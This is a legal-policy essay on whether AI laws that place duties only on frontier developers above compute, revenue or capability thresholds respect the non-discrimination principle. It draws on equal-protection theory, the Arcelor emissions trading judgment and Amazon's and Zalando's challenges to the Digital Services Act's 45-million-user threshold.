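# Non-discrimination and the targeting of AI obligations at frontier developers

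## Treating like cases alike, and how AI laws choose whom to regulate

In regulatory law, non-discrimination requires rule-makers to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise. Most people know the principle from cases about race or sex, but businesses also rely on it. For example, European steelmakers went to court over an emissions trading scheme that covered steel but not aluminium or chemicals.

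Laws on advanced AI raise the same kind of complaint, because most of them put their heaviest duties on a few frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the most capable general-purpose models. Typical duties are to test models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Legislators usually identify these developers with a threshold, a measurable level above which a duty applies. Some thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others are based on money or on what a model can do. Developers below the threshold are exempt, though some of them may have models nearly as capable as those above it.

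Is that unequal treatment? The answer depends on which developers count as comparable, and on how closely the line follows the danger.

### The Commission's definition

The usual reference for precautionary rules is section 6.3 of the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a possible serious harm before scientists can say how large the risk is. The Commission had health and the environment in mind, and it worried that governments would use precaution as a cover for protectionism. The communication is guidance and does not change the treaties, but the principles in section 6.3 apply to all risk management.

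Under this definition, a measure should not treat comparable situations differently or different situations in the same way. Objective grounds can justify either. The second rule matters a good deal for AI because a law that required the same long safety report from OpenAI and from a two-person start-up with a harmless model would break it.

In this definition, situations are comparable when they are alike in the respects that matter for the rule's purpose. An objective justification is a reason for different treatment that rests on a factual criterion, serves the rule's lawful aim and is proportionate to that aim. A rule that names no group can still discriminate if it burdens one group without adequate justification, which lawyers call de facto discrimination. A revenue threshold might do this if only American companies exceeded it and revenue had nothing to do with the danger.

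The Commission also warned that precautionary measures should protect people equally well, and that authorities should not use a product's country of origin or production process as an arbitrary ground for treating it differently. The point about origin is easy to apply to AI. A rule that is stricter on Chinese models than on American models with the same abilities needs a justification other than origin. The point about production process is harder to apply, because training compute is part of how a model is made. Two models with identical abilities can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold because one developer trained more efficiently. Since the warning covers only arbitrary distinctions, it allows such a threshold if training compute is good evidence of risk, but defenders of compute thresholds have to show that it is.

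Non-discrimination concerns how a measure treats the people and products it covers compared with those it leaves out, whereas proportionality concerns how heavy the measure is relative to the level of protection the authorities have chosen. Consistency concerns how the measure compares with earlier ones in similar fields, so a rule can match every precedent and still single out the wrong companies.

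### Is the principle empty?

The definition doesn't specify which companies are comparable. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, Westen (1982) uses this gap to attack the whole principle. Any two companies are alike in some ways and different in others, so "treat likes alike" can't be applied without some outside value that determines which similarities matter. Westen argues that this value already determines how to treat each company, so appealing to equality adds nothing.

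Suppose, for example, that the outside value is that anyone who builds a model able to help with a biological weapon must test it. Company A has built such a model, so A must test it. Company B has also built one, so B must test it. Neither conclusion requires comparing A with B. Westen wrote, in a passage Burton quotes in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, that statements of equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler statements of rights. Westen also thought that reasoning through equality caused confusion, and wanted lawyers to stop explaining their conclusions that way. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, found the argument convincing for at least some American equal protection decisions, because no standard drawn from equality itself can establish that two people are "similarly situated".

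Westen seems right that the principle of treating like cases alike cannot itself determine which cases are alike. One can reply that it still requires rule-makers to state a criterion and defend it. Suppose legislators require developer A to test its model but exempt developer B, whose model is just as dangerous. The duty may be sound, and A has no right to avoid testing, so A can object only that B was exempted. That objection is not covered by any right that can be defined without comparing A to others. A follower of Westen could answer that A has a right not to be singled out without a reason. That may be so, but this right depends on a comparison, and it seems very similar to non-discrimination.

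American law has largely taken the second view. Farrell writes in *Successful Rational Basis Claims in the Supreme Court from the 1971 Term* that it has been clear at least since a 1949 article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek that equal protection limits how governments may classify, and that a classification must be related in a certain way to the law's purpose. So part of the requirement's content does come from outside it, from the law's purpose, and the requirement adds a duty to connect the classification to that purpose.

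How much that duty constrains legislators depends on who checks the connection between a law's purpose and the line it draws. Under the ordinary American test, known as rational basis review, a law survives if legislators could reasonably have believed that the line served some conceivable purpose, even if they were wrong. Farrell counted ten successful challenges and one hundred failures in the Supreme Court over twenty-five years. In the successful cases, the justices tended to look for the law's actual purpose and for evidence that the line really correlated with it. European judges can also be deferential. The Commission noted that where EU institutions have broad discretion, the Court of Justice looks only for manifest error, misuse of power or a manifest excess of their powers. Courts may therefore uphold a poor threshold.

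Westen's charge of confusion is right on one point, the remedy. If leaving out B is unjustified, legislators can satisfy equality either by regulating B or by releasing A. Lee's *The First Amendment Doctrine of Underbreadth* describes the same choice in free speech law, where a legislature that has banned picketing on some topics can cure the inequality by banning all picketing. So even if an AI company proves discrimination, it still needs an argument about the danger to show that its own duties should be removed.

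### Two ways for a line to miss

*Equal Protection of the Laws*, an encyclopedia article on the American clause, credits Tussman and tenBroek with showing that banning every unequal rule would mean banning legislation, since all laws apply to some people and not to others. They instead offered a way to describe how a classification goes wrong. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases without the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses cases with that risk.

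Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a law regulates the 12 models above a compute threshold, 7 of which are dangerous. The law is over-inclusive because it burdens the developers of the 5 harmless models for no benefit. It is also under-inclusive because 3 dangerous models fall below the threshold. The remaining 85 models are harmless, and the law correctly leaves them unregulated.

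Each error corresponds to one half of the Commission's definition. Over-inclusion treats different situations alike, because the 5 harmless models get the same duties as the 7 dangerous ones. Under-inclusion treats comparable situations differently, because the 3 unregulated dangerous models are as dangerous as the 7 regulated ones. Both comparisons are with the 7 correctly regulated models. The developer of one of the 5 could equally compare its model with the 85 harmless models that are not regulated, and complain that comparable situations are treated differently. A company will choose whichever comparison is easier to prove.

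Legislators can move the line. Here are two other positions for the same 100 models, with invented but plausible numbers.

| Position of the line | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models burdened | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Original | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Lower | 25 | 9 | 16 | 1 |

Lowering the line extends the duties to 2 more dangerous models and 11 more harmless ones, while raising it exempts 3 more dangerous models and 4 more harmless ones. Let *H* be the harm that the duties prevent at one dangerous model, minus their cost to its developer, and let *B* be the cost of the same duties at one harmless model. The lower line is better than the original when 2*H* is greater than 11*B*, or when *H* is more than 5.5 times *B*. The higher line is better than the original when 4*B* is greater than 3*H*, or when *H* is less than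 about 1.3 times *B*. Between those values, the original line is the best of the three.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, a review of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's 2003 book of the same name, Stein reports that over-inclusion is traditionally considered a graver breach of equal protection than under-inclusion, because it reaches "the innocent bystander". By the arithmetic, however, under-inclusion is worse when the danger is very large. If *H* is a chance of mass casualties and *B* is the cost of a safety report, the ratio is far above 5.5 and the threshold should be lower. A legislator who keeps it high must think that little danger lies below it, that the duties would be too heavy for small developers, or that no agency could supervise so many.

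Some error is unavoidable. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the minimum driving age of sixteen as an example. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly, and some older drivers do not. Age is a proxy, an easily measured property that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The alternative is to decide each case on its merits, like telling a police officer to "ensure safe driving" instead of ticketing everyone who drives above fifty-five miles per hour. That removes the mismatch between the proxy and safe driving, but it gives the officer a great deal of power. In the later book, as Stein recounts it, Schauer adds that testing every individual would be far too expensive, and that a line is just if it is statistically sound and not arbitrary.

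The cost argument is weaker for frontier AI than for teenage drivers, because few models are near the frontier and experts could examine each one. The argument is much stronger for the enormous number of small models that developers build and adapt every year.

Legislatures can defend gaps in coverage by saying that they may deal with one part of a problem at a time, but this defence has limits. Lee cites a 1975 case in which the city of Jacksonville had banned drive-in cinemas from showing nudity and justified the ban as a traffic measure. The Supreme Court rejected that justification because plenty of other scenes would also distract a passing driver. The case concerned speech, where American judges are stricter than they are with business regulation, but the reasoning applies to both. An omission that makes no sense for the stated purpose is evidence of some other purpose.

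When a law treats like cases differently, people usually suspect political influence. Lee reports that Tussman and tenBroek denied that political pressure is a fair reason to exempt the powerful from a law that binds weaker parties in the same position. AI thresholds mostly do the opposite, since they bind some of the richest companies in the world and exempt small ones. They can still be suspect, because companies also lobby for rules that would hold back their competitors, as American newspapers did against telephone companies that wanted to enter electronic publishing.

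Another difficulty with the example of the 100 models is that, in reality, nobody knows all the numbers. A regulator can count the models above and below a line, but when a rule is precautionary, it cannot be sure how many on each side are dangerous. For that reason, the Commission also wanted authorities to review such measures as the science improves.

### Four kinds of threshold

Moving a regulatory threshold to miss fewer dangerous developers means covering more low-risk ones, and vice versa. A criterion more closely tied to danger can reduce both errors, and AI legislators have four main kinds of criteria to choose from.

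| Threshold | What it measures | When the figure is available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | As a forecast before training, exactly at the end | The developer from its own logs; a cloud provider from chip use |
| Cost or revenue | Spending on a model, or a company's yearly income | Cost from budgets and then invoices; revenue after the year closes | Accountants and tax authorities |
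| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Once there is a model to test, during or after training | The developer, and outside evaluators with access |
| Assessed risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | After experts have studied the model, its safeguards and its likely users | Other experts, who may well disagree |

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP here is a total count, not a speed. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over the 10²⁵ threshold above which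 the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. In EU law, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to society that is tied to a platform's reach or a model's capabilities.

A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it already knows roughly where the model will fall. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this the main virtue of compute thresholds. They also call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. The American experience with compute thresholds, in a 2023 executive order and a vetoed California bill, helps to test that judgement. They advise using compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look.

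Money is a less direct measure of danger than compute. The cost of a training run follows its compute, though chip prices and salaries distort it. Revenue has no direct link to any one model. A firm can earn billions from a harmless product, while a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model may have no sales. Legislators who use revenue usually want to distinguish companies by whether they can afford a compliance department, rather than by how dangerous their models are. Revenue thresholds also suit entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of its size or activity and not to a particular model or use.

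Capability thresholds come closer to the purpose of the rule. One could be set at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues judge capabilities a better proxy than compute and easier to evaluate than risk, and would use them to trigger the additional safety measures. Capability thresholds take effect later, though, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The tests can also miss capabilities, since a failed attempt may mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out.

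Assessed risk is the most principled of the four and the least reliable. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries use similar thresholds. In American aviation, as Koessler and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can base their calculations on long records of component failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and a company whose duties depend on its own risk estimate has a strong incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

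This ordering makes an objective justification difficult, because the criterion must be factual and also serve the rule's aim. Compute and revenue are factual, but their link to danger is open to dispute. Assessed risk is what the rule is meant to address, but any estimate of it is partly guesswork.

Combining two thresholds eases the problem. Evaluators could test only the 25 models above the lower line in the table. If the tests were perfect, the 9 dangerous models would get the full duties and the 16 harmless ones would only have to be tested. The one dangerous model below the line would not be tested at all. The first threshold should therefore be low and carry light duties, because later testing can exempt harmless models above it from the full duties but cannot catch dangerous models below it.

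Distillation can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability for far less compute. If regulators count only the operations used to train the new model, it may fall well below a threshold that the original exceeded, even though the two are nearly comparable for the purpose of the rule. Counting the original's operations as well would fix this in principle, but someone would have to find out where the training data came from, which the developer may not want to disclose.

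Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, raise a different difficulty. A user can retrain one for a new task or remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the first developer cannot recall the copies. The threshold may therefore cover the right model but miss the person who makes it dangerous, because someone with no revenue and a rented computer falls far below every threshold.

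## European emissions trading: steel regulated, aluminium and chemicals left out

European judges have already considered a law that regulated some sources of a danger, in this case carbon dioxide, and left out others. In 2003 the European Union created a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. From January 2005 the scheme covered energy plants, steelworks, the mineral industry (cement and glass, for example), and pulp and paper mills. It did not cover aluminium or chemicals, although both industries emit carbon dioxide and sell materials that can replace steel.

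Several steelmakers asked the French authorities to stop applying the scheme to them. When they got no reply, they went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It rejected their claims about property rights and business freedom, but thought that the complaint of unequal treatment raised a real problem. Only the EU's own courts can strike down an EU law, so the French judges referred the question to the European Court of Justice. A Grand Chamber of thirteen judges decided the case, *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre*, on 16 December 2008. Applying a three-stage test, the Court found that the steelmakers were in a comparable position to the sectors left out and had been disadvantaged, but that the difference in treatment was justified.

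### How the market worked

Each plant in the scheme needed a permit. Every year its operator had to hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide the plant emitted. National governments decided how many allowances to issue, and gave away at least 95% of them in the first three years. An operator could sell any allowances it didn't need, and had to buy more if its emissions exceeded its allocation. Operators that handed in too few paid a penalty, at first €40 a tonne and later €100, and still owed the missing allowances.

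The total number of allowances limited the plants' combined emissions, and trading affected only which plants made the cuts. Suppose avoiding one tonne of emissions would cost a steelworks €50 and a power station €10. If the power station makes the cut and sells its spare allowance to the steelworks for €30, total emissions are the same and each company is €20 better off. These gains come from differences in what it costs each company to cut emissions, so adding more kinds of industry should make the cuts cheaper overall.

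### Comparable for what purpose?

The Court started from the definition of equal treatment that the Commission had used in its 2000 guidance on precaution. It held that whether two situations are comparable depends mainly on the subject-matter and purpose of the act that distinguishes between them, and on the principles of the act's field. Westen thought every such comparison needs an outside value, and the judges looked for it in the directive and the treaty behind it.

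The directive was an environmental measure meant to reduce greenhouse gas emissions at the lowest cost, and the treaty bases environmental policy on precaution and the principle that polluters should pay. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a blast furnace or a chemical works, and any industry that emits can trade allowances. So the judges found steel, chemicals and non-ferrous metals (the group that includes aluminium) comparable.

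The steelmakers had stressed competition, and Arcelor pointed out in a related case that carmakers were switching to aluminium for bonnets and doors. The Court held at this stage that competition could not be decisive. That seems right for this directive, since an aluminium smelter's emissions warm the climate just as much whether or not aluminium competes with steel. The EU institutions had argued that steel was different because the sector emitted so much more. The Court held that the quantity of emissions was not essential either, partly because the market was meant to include companies with different potential for cuts.

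When judges describe a law's purpose this broadly, complainants can easily show that they are comparable to the companies left out, but will find it much harder to show that they differ from the other companies the law covers. Arcelor made both arguments in the General Court case *Arcelor SA v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2010), where the parent company sought damages and partial annulment of the directive. It argued that steelmakers had almost no technical means left to cut emissions, which made them a "natural loser" in the market, and that treating them like the other covered industries was therefore unequal. The judges replied that all the covered industries were comparable for the purpose of reducing emissions, and that Arcelor had not shown that steel was a special case.

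### A legal duty is enough of a disadvantage

Different treatment breaches the principle only if it puts someone at a disadvantage. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission denied that emissions trading put the steel industry at a disadvantage. In their view, the excluded industries also had to help meet Europe's climate commitments, through other measures that were probably more expensive than trading.

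The European Court of Justice rejected the argument that steelmakers were not at a disadvantage. They had to hold permits and surrender allowances or pay penalties, while EU law placed no such duties on aluminium or chemical producers. That difference in legal position was a disadvantage even if it did not always cost steelmakers money. National measures could not offset it, because EU law did not determine what those measures would be.

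Arcelor's lawyers admitted to the General Court that the company had sold surplus allowances in 2006 at a profit of €101 million. This badly damaged its claim that the scheme violated its property rights, because that claim depended on actual losses. The admission would not have defeated its claim of disadvantage, which depended only on the legal duties the scheme imposed.

Almost any regulatory threshold will meet this second condition, because a threshold imposes duties on the companies on one side of it and not on those on the other. If the companies on both sides are also comparable, the only remaining question is whether the difference in treatment is justified.

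### What the legislature had to show

The Court applied the usual standard of objective justification, which requires a difference in treatment to rest on a reasonable criterion tied to a lawful aim and to be proportionate to that aim. The legislature has to show that such criteria exist and give the judges enough information to check, so a company challenging the law doesn't have to prove that the line is arbitrary.

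The judges also allowed the legislature broad discretion over political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments. The legislature still had to consider the technical and scientific data available at the time, and its choice could not lead to results manifestly less appropriate than those of other suitable measures.

The institutions relied on how much each sector emitted directly and how many plants officials would have to supervise. The emission figures came from a March 2001 economic study, which the steelmakers also used.

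| Sector | Direct CO2 emissions (million tonnes; 1990 for the first three) | Covered from 2005? |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 174.8 | Yes |
| Chemicals | 26.2 | No |
| Non-ferrous metals | 16.2 | No |
| Pulp and paper | 10.6 | Yes |

For non-ferrous metals, the Court relied on emissions alone. Steel emitted almost eleven times as much, and the judges considered this enough to justify different treatment in the first stage of the scheme. They said the legislature did not need to count indirect emissions, such as those from generating the electricity a factory buys.

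The deciding fact for chemicals was the number of installations. The sector had about 34,000, while the whole scheme covered about 10,000. Including them would have more than quadrupled the number of participants in an untested market, and the judges accepted that this might have disrupted it. Administrative feasibility can therefore justify leaving out companies that contribute to the same harm. The sector's installations emitted only about 770 tonnes each on average, which also suggests that most were too small to be worth supervising.

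The quantity of emissions can be inessential to whether two industries are comparable and still be decisive in justifying their different treatment, because these are separate questions. An industry that emits 16 million tonnes contributes to climate change in the same way as one that emits 175 million, so the legislature owes it and its competitors an explanation for leaving it out. The explanation can be that regulating the larger source first does more good for the same effort.

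### The steelmakers' best evidence

Emissions vary widely between chemical plants, which the average of 770 tonnes does not show. Using the European pollution register for 2001, the steelmakers argued that only 96 installations produced nearly 59% of the chemical sector's carbon dioxide. On that basis, the EU could have covered only the chemical plants above a size threshold, with very little extra paperwork.

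The Court answered that the register listed "facilities", each of which could be an industrial complex with several installations on one site. The figures did not show how many installations the 96 sites contained, so the judges could not verify that a small number of installations caused most of the emissions.

The distinction between sites and installations weakens the argument only slightly. If each of the 96 sites had contained twenty installations, the total would still have been under 2,000, compared with the 10,000 already in the scheme. Applying the 59% share to the institutions' own total for the sector suggests that the sites emitted about 15 million tonnes, more than the entire pulp and paper industry. This estimate is rough because the share and the total come from different years, and the steelmakers thought the total was too low.

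This part of the judgment also fits poorly with the rule that the legislature must justify the difference in treatment. The two might be reconciled if the figure of 34,000 met the legislature's burden and the steelmakers then had to rebut it. Even so, the Court accepted a simple count of plants from the institutions but expected the steelmakers to produce a breakdown that the public register did not contain. The Court could have asked the institutions for that breakdown.

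A defender of the ruling could say that judges who insisted on the best possible line between regulated and exempt industries would end up designing the market themselves. Fleerackers (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight?*, counts more than a hundred court applications against the trading directive and related measures since 2003, so judges would have had many chances to do this. The iron and steel industry was one of the most frequent litigants. This risk is a good reason to let legislators choose between reasonable lines, but they should still have to show that they considered the obvious alternative.

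The steelmakers' other strong argument was that emissions of 16.2 million tonnes could not be too little to justify covering non-ferrous metals when the scheme covered pulp and paper, which emitted 10.6 million. The judges recorded this argument but never answered it. They said that the legislature could choose whole sectors and had no duty to set an emissions threshold in each one, but that does not explain why it chose pulp and paper over a sector with higher emissions.

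The steelmakers complained about the treatment of steel and aluminium, and covering paper did them no harm. Paper mills may also have been easier to monitor, although the judgment contains no finding on that. But the legislature had offered the level of emissions as one of its decisive criteria, and the inclusion of paper is evidence that something else also influenced the choice. A stricter court would have asked the legislature to identify that other factor.

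### Starting small, on two conditions

Much of this leniency comes from the Court's view that a legislature may set up or restructure a complex system in steps. The carbon market was new, and too many participants might have disrupted it, while too few would have left it without enough buyers and sellers. The EU began with about 10,000 installations that produced nearly half of its carbon dioxide. edie's *European Court of Justice* reported that the Court's Advocate General, Miguel Poiares Maduro, had also advised the judges before they ruled that the EU could leave some industries out of the initial phases.

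The Court attached two conditions. The legislature must use objective criteria from the outset, based on the technical and scientific information available when it acts. It must also review the measure, including the choice of sectors, at reasonable intervals.

The need to start small explains why the directive left out some companies, but not why it left out those companies in particular. Covering only firms whose names begin with the letters A to M would also have kept the numbers down, but would plainly have failed the first condition. Each sector's emissions and number of plants were at least facts about the problem the directive addressed.

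The review condition means that a justification can expire. The Court accepted both exclusions only for the first stage of the scheme, when officials had no experience of running it. It did not say what interval between reviews is reasonable, or what would follow if a legislature reviewed its choice of sectors and kept it without good reason. It did not need to, because the directive itself required a report by June 2006 on adding chemicals, aluminium and other sectors. The Commission published that report in November 2006 and proposed the extension before the Court ruled. A legislature that had not promised a review would have been in a weaker position.

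### The excluded industries join

Eleven months before the judgment, the European Commission recommended adding petrochemicals, ammonia and aluminium to the emissions trading scheme in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). It argued that a wider market would offer more and possibly cheaper ways to cut emissions, and that companies could measure the new emissions accurately enough. It estimated that the new sectors and gases would add as much as 100 million tonnes, or 4.6% of the allowances for 2008 to 2012.

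The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009) extended emissions trading to aluminium and chemicals four months after the steelmakers lost their case. It covers all production of primary aluminium, and other non-ferrous metal plants whose combustion units exceed 20 megawatts. It covers only certain chemicals, including all production of ammonia and nitric acid, but bulk organic chemicals only at plants that can produce more than 100 tonnes a day. Member states had until the end of 2012 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2009/29*, so the newly covered plants stayed outside the scheme for its first two trading periods, which lasted eight years.

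These size limits are close to what the steelmakers had asked for. They show that the EU could regulate part of the chemical industry without covering all 34,000 installations, though they do not show that it could have done so in 2003. The European Commission reported that some governments issued too many allowances in the first period because they lacked verified emissions data, and that the market price corrected quickly once the data arrived. This supports the case for starting with a limited group and learning from it.

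According to the same proposal, the largest 7% of installations produced 60% of the scheme's emissions, while the 1,400 smallest produced 0.14%, or roughly 3 million tonnes. Officials were therefore supervising 1,400 small plants that together emitted about a fifth of the rough estimate for the 96 excluded chemical sites. If the original line was meant to target large emissions, it was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

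The 2009 directive also let member states exempt small installations, those emitting less than 25,000 tonnes a year, from emissions trading. It required equivalent measures, such as a tax, for as long as a plant stayed out. This exemption is fairer than the one in the Arcelor case because the excluded plants still have to contribute. EU law itself requires the substitute measures, so a larger competitor has less reason to complain that it alone carries a burden.

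### What the test asks of any threshold

The Court's reasoning can be turned into questions about any rule that imposes duties only above a threshold, whether the threshold is set in tonnes of carbon dioxide or number of users.

- What is the rule for, and do the parties below the line contribute to the same problem? If they do, they are comparable, even if they contribute less or do not compete with those above it.
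- Which legal duties apply on one side only? An exempt party may face substitute duties, but they count for little unless the law that draws the line also requires them.
- Which measurable fact separates the two sides, how does it relate to the purpose, and did the legislature have the evidence when it acted?
- Does that fact also explain the smallest party inside the line and the largest one outside it? These are the cases where a different, unstated reason is most likely to show.
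- If the reason for an exemption is the number of parties to supervise, could a size limit catch the few that matter most?
- Who must review the line, by what date, and could the review actually move it?

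## Amazon and the EU's stricter duties for platforms with 45 million users

The emissions scheme separated regulated from unregulated companies mainly by industry. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 does so by number of users, which makes it a closer model for AI laws that use numerical thresholds. Amazon challenged the Act's threshold in court, partly for unequal treatment.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and show it to the public. These include social networks and marketplaces where outside sellers post offers. All platforms have some duties, but the heaviest apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, averaged over six months. That is about a tenth of the EU's population. Anyone who sees the content counts as an active user, whether or not they buy or post anything. Once a service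 reaches the threshold, the European Commission designates it a "very large online platform".

The provider must then assess the systemic risks its service creates and change the service where necessary. It must also pay a supervisory fee, fund an independent audit, set up a compliance department, give researchers access to data, and publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. If it recommends content or products to users, it must offer an option that does not rely on personal profiles. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Courthouse News' *Europe alerts Amazon* (2025).

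Amazon published figures in February 2023 that put its European store above 45 million users, and the Commission designated the store that April. Amazon did not dispute the count but argued that the threshold itself was unlawful because it violated five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including equal treatment and the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the whole action on 19 November 2025 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2025).

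### How the Court linked reach to risk

The act lists four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content, including offers of illegal products;
- harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children and people's well-being.

Amazon argued that a marketplace could not create systemic risks because it was not part of a system. It said that one bank's failure can bring down others because banks lend to one another, whereas a failing marketplace does not endanger its competitors. The General Court rejected the comparison. It held that the act targets dangers to society at large, meaning those that could affect a large share of people living in the EU, and that marketplaces can create such dangers even if they are independent of one another.

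On this reading, the number of users matters because it determines how many people a harmful item can reach. Amazon claimed that dangerous products would not spread faster on a platform with more users. The judges replied that Amazon had offered no evidence for this and that, in any case, more users meant more people who could obtain a dangerous product.

### Treating shops like social networks

Amazon's first complaint about equality was that the act treated different situations alike. It argued that social networks and search engines create risks to elections, public health and free expression, while the advertisements and reviews on a marketplace are mostly about products. It therefore wanted the act to exempt marketplaces from the extra duties.

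Amazon's own advertising rules banned political campaigning, religious advocacy, discriminatory content and pictures of children in dangerous situations. The General Court took these rules as evidence that people could use a shop's advertisements or reviews to spread such material. Amazon also accepted that illegal products could appear on marketplaces. The judges concluded that large marketplaces could create many of the listed risks, and that applying the same duties to them and to social networks was therefore not manifestly inappropriate.

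This shows that a marketplace can create the same kinds of risk as a social network, but not that the risks are equally large. A product review could contain a lie about an election, for example, but few voters would see it. According to DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (2026), the judges in the similar case of the fashion retailer Zalando seem to have acknowledged that some platforms may pose greater risks than others.

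The best defence of the uniform rule is that its main duty varies with the service. Each provider assesses its own risks, so a shop with little effect on elections should have little to correct. That defence is weaker for the advertising archive, which every very large platform must publish in much the same form.

### Treating large shops differently from other sellers

Amazon's second complaint was that the act treated comparable situations differently, because smaller marketplaces and ordinary online retailers were exempt from the extra duties. It argued that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, since large ones have a reputation to protect. If so, the threshold imposes the extra duties on the safer companies.

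The General Court answered that a good record would not rule out future harm. As long as a marketplace has 45 million users, a failure in its checks could expose many people to illegal content.

Suppose that each month one in 1,000 users sees a dangerous product on a marketplace with 50 million users, and one in 100 does on a marketplace with 2 million. The smaller marketplace is ten times as risky for each user, but it exposes 20,000 people while the larger one exposes 50,000. So Amazon could be right about small marketplaces and still be the largest single source of exposure. But twenty-five such small marketplaces, with 50 million users in total, would expose 500,000 people.

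The Court's reasoning therefore holds for a comparison between one platform and another, but not necessarily for one between a large platform and all the small ones combined. The EU could reply that twenty-five audits cost far more than one, much as it relied on the number of chemical plants in the steelmakers' case. It also has a better answer than it had in that case, because the same act imposes basic duties against illegal products on small marketplaces.

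Amazon also pointed out that a platform could reach most of the people in one country and still have too few users across the EU. Only four member states have more than 45 million inhabitants. The judges replied that such a platform was less likely to create risks at EU level, and that Amazon had not explained why risks to democracy were purely national when the EU also holds elections. That answer is weak for national elections, because a network used by 8 million people in a country of 10 million could affect that country's elections far more than a shop with 50 million customers across the EU.

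The EU fared better on the comparison with retailers. A retailer that sells only its own goods knows what it puts on its website. Several million outside sellers use Amazon's store, and EU law generally does not hold a platform liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about. A large platform can therefore spread illegal offers unknowingly and without liability, which is a good reason to require it to look for risks.

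In the steelmakers' case, the judges first asked whether the industries were comparable and then whether the difference in treatment was justified. In Amazon's case they largely merged the two questions. Pingen (2025), in *GC*, reads the ruling as a finding that very large marketplaces and smaller ones are not comparable. The judges did hold that the risks differ in scale and impact, but they concluded only that the distinction was not arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. They would say the same of a justified difference in treatment between comparable companies.

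The choice between these readings matters because legislators have to justify treating large and small platforms differently only if the two are comparable. The steelmakers' case suggests that legislators may then also have to review the line they drew.

### How closely the judges looked

The General Court gave the legislature broad discretion, as the judges in the steelmakers' case had. Where legislators have that discretion, a distinction breaches equal treatment only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate to the law's aim. On the freedom to conduct a business, the General Court added that the act was not unlawful merely because a less restrictive alternative existed.

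Amazon had proposed two alternatives to relying only on user numbers. The Commission could assess each platform's actual effect on society, or the law could presume that a platform above the threshold was risky and let the company rebut this, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. Amazon argued that the extra work would be modest because so few platforms reach 45 million users. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the act and rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, costlier and less certain. The judges accepted this reasoning, noting that Amazon did not deny the added time and cost.

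Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs the European Centre for International Political Economy, told Courthouse News that the ruling put convenience ahead of a genuine assessment of risk. In the same article, the competition lawyer Thomas Höppner replied that size is a fair basis for different treatment, because large platforms can create systemic risks that smaller ones typically do not. User numbers are relevant to the risk, and people go without the extra protection while officials argue about each platform. But the judges never explained why a presumption that companies could rebut would be too slow for such a small group.

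The judges also did not explain why the line should be at 45 million rather than, say, 30 million. The act treats a tenth of the population as a significant share, and nothing in the Court's reasoning suggests that the danger rises suddenly at that point. This is probably unavoidable when a quantity increases gradually. The judges were testing whether the legislature had made an obvious mistake, and a round-number threshold based on a relevant measure passes that test.

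### Zalando and the problem of counting users

Zalando had lost a similar case on 3 September 2025, but it did dispute its user count. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part of the business is a platform under the act. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated that only about 30 million should count, based on the outside sellers' share of sales.

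According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed to it. The General Court also rejected Zalando's equal treatment argument and thought it reasonable to rely on a simple user threshold, as Courthouse News reported in *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025).

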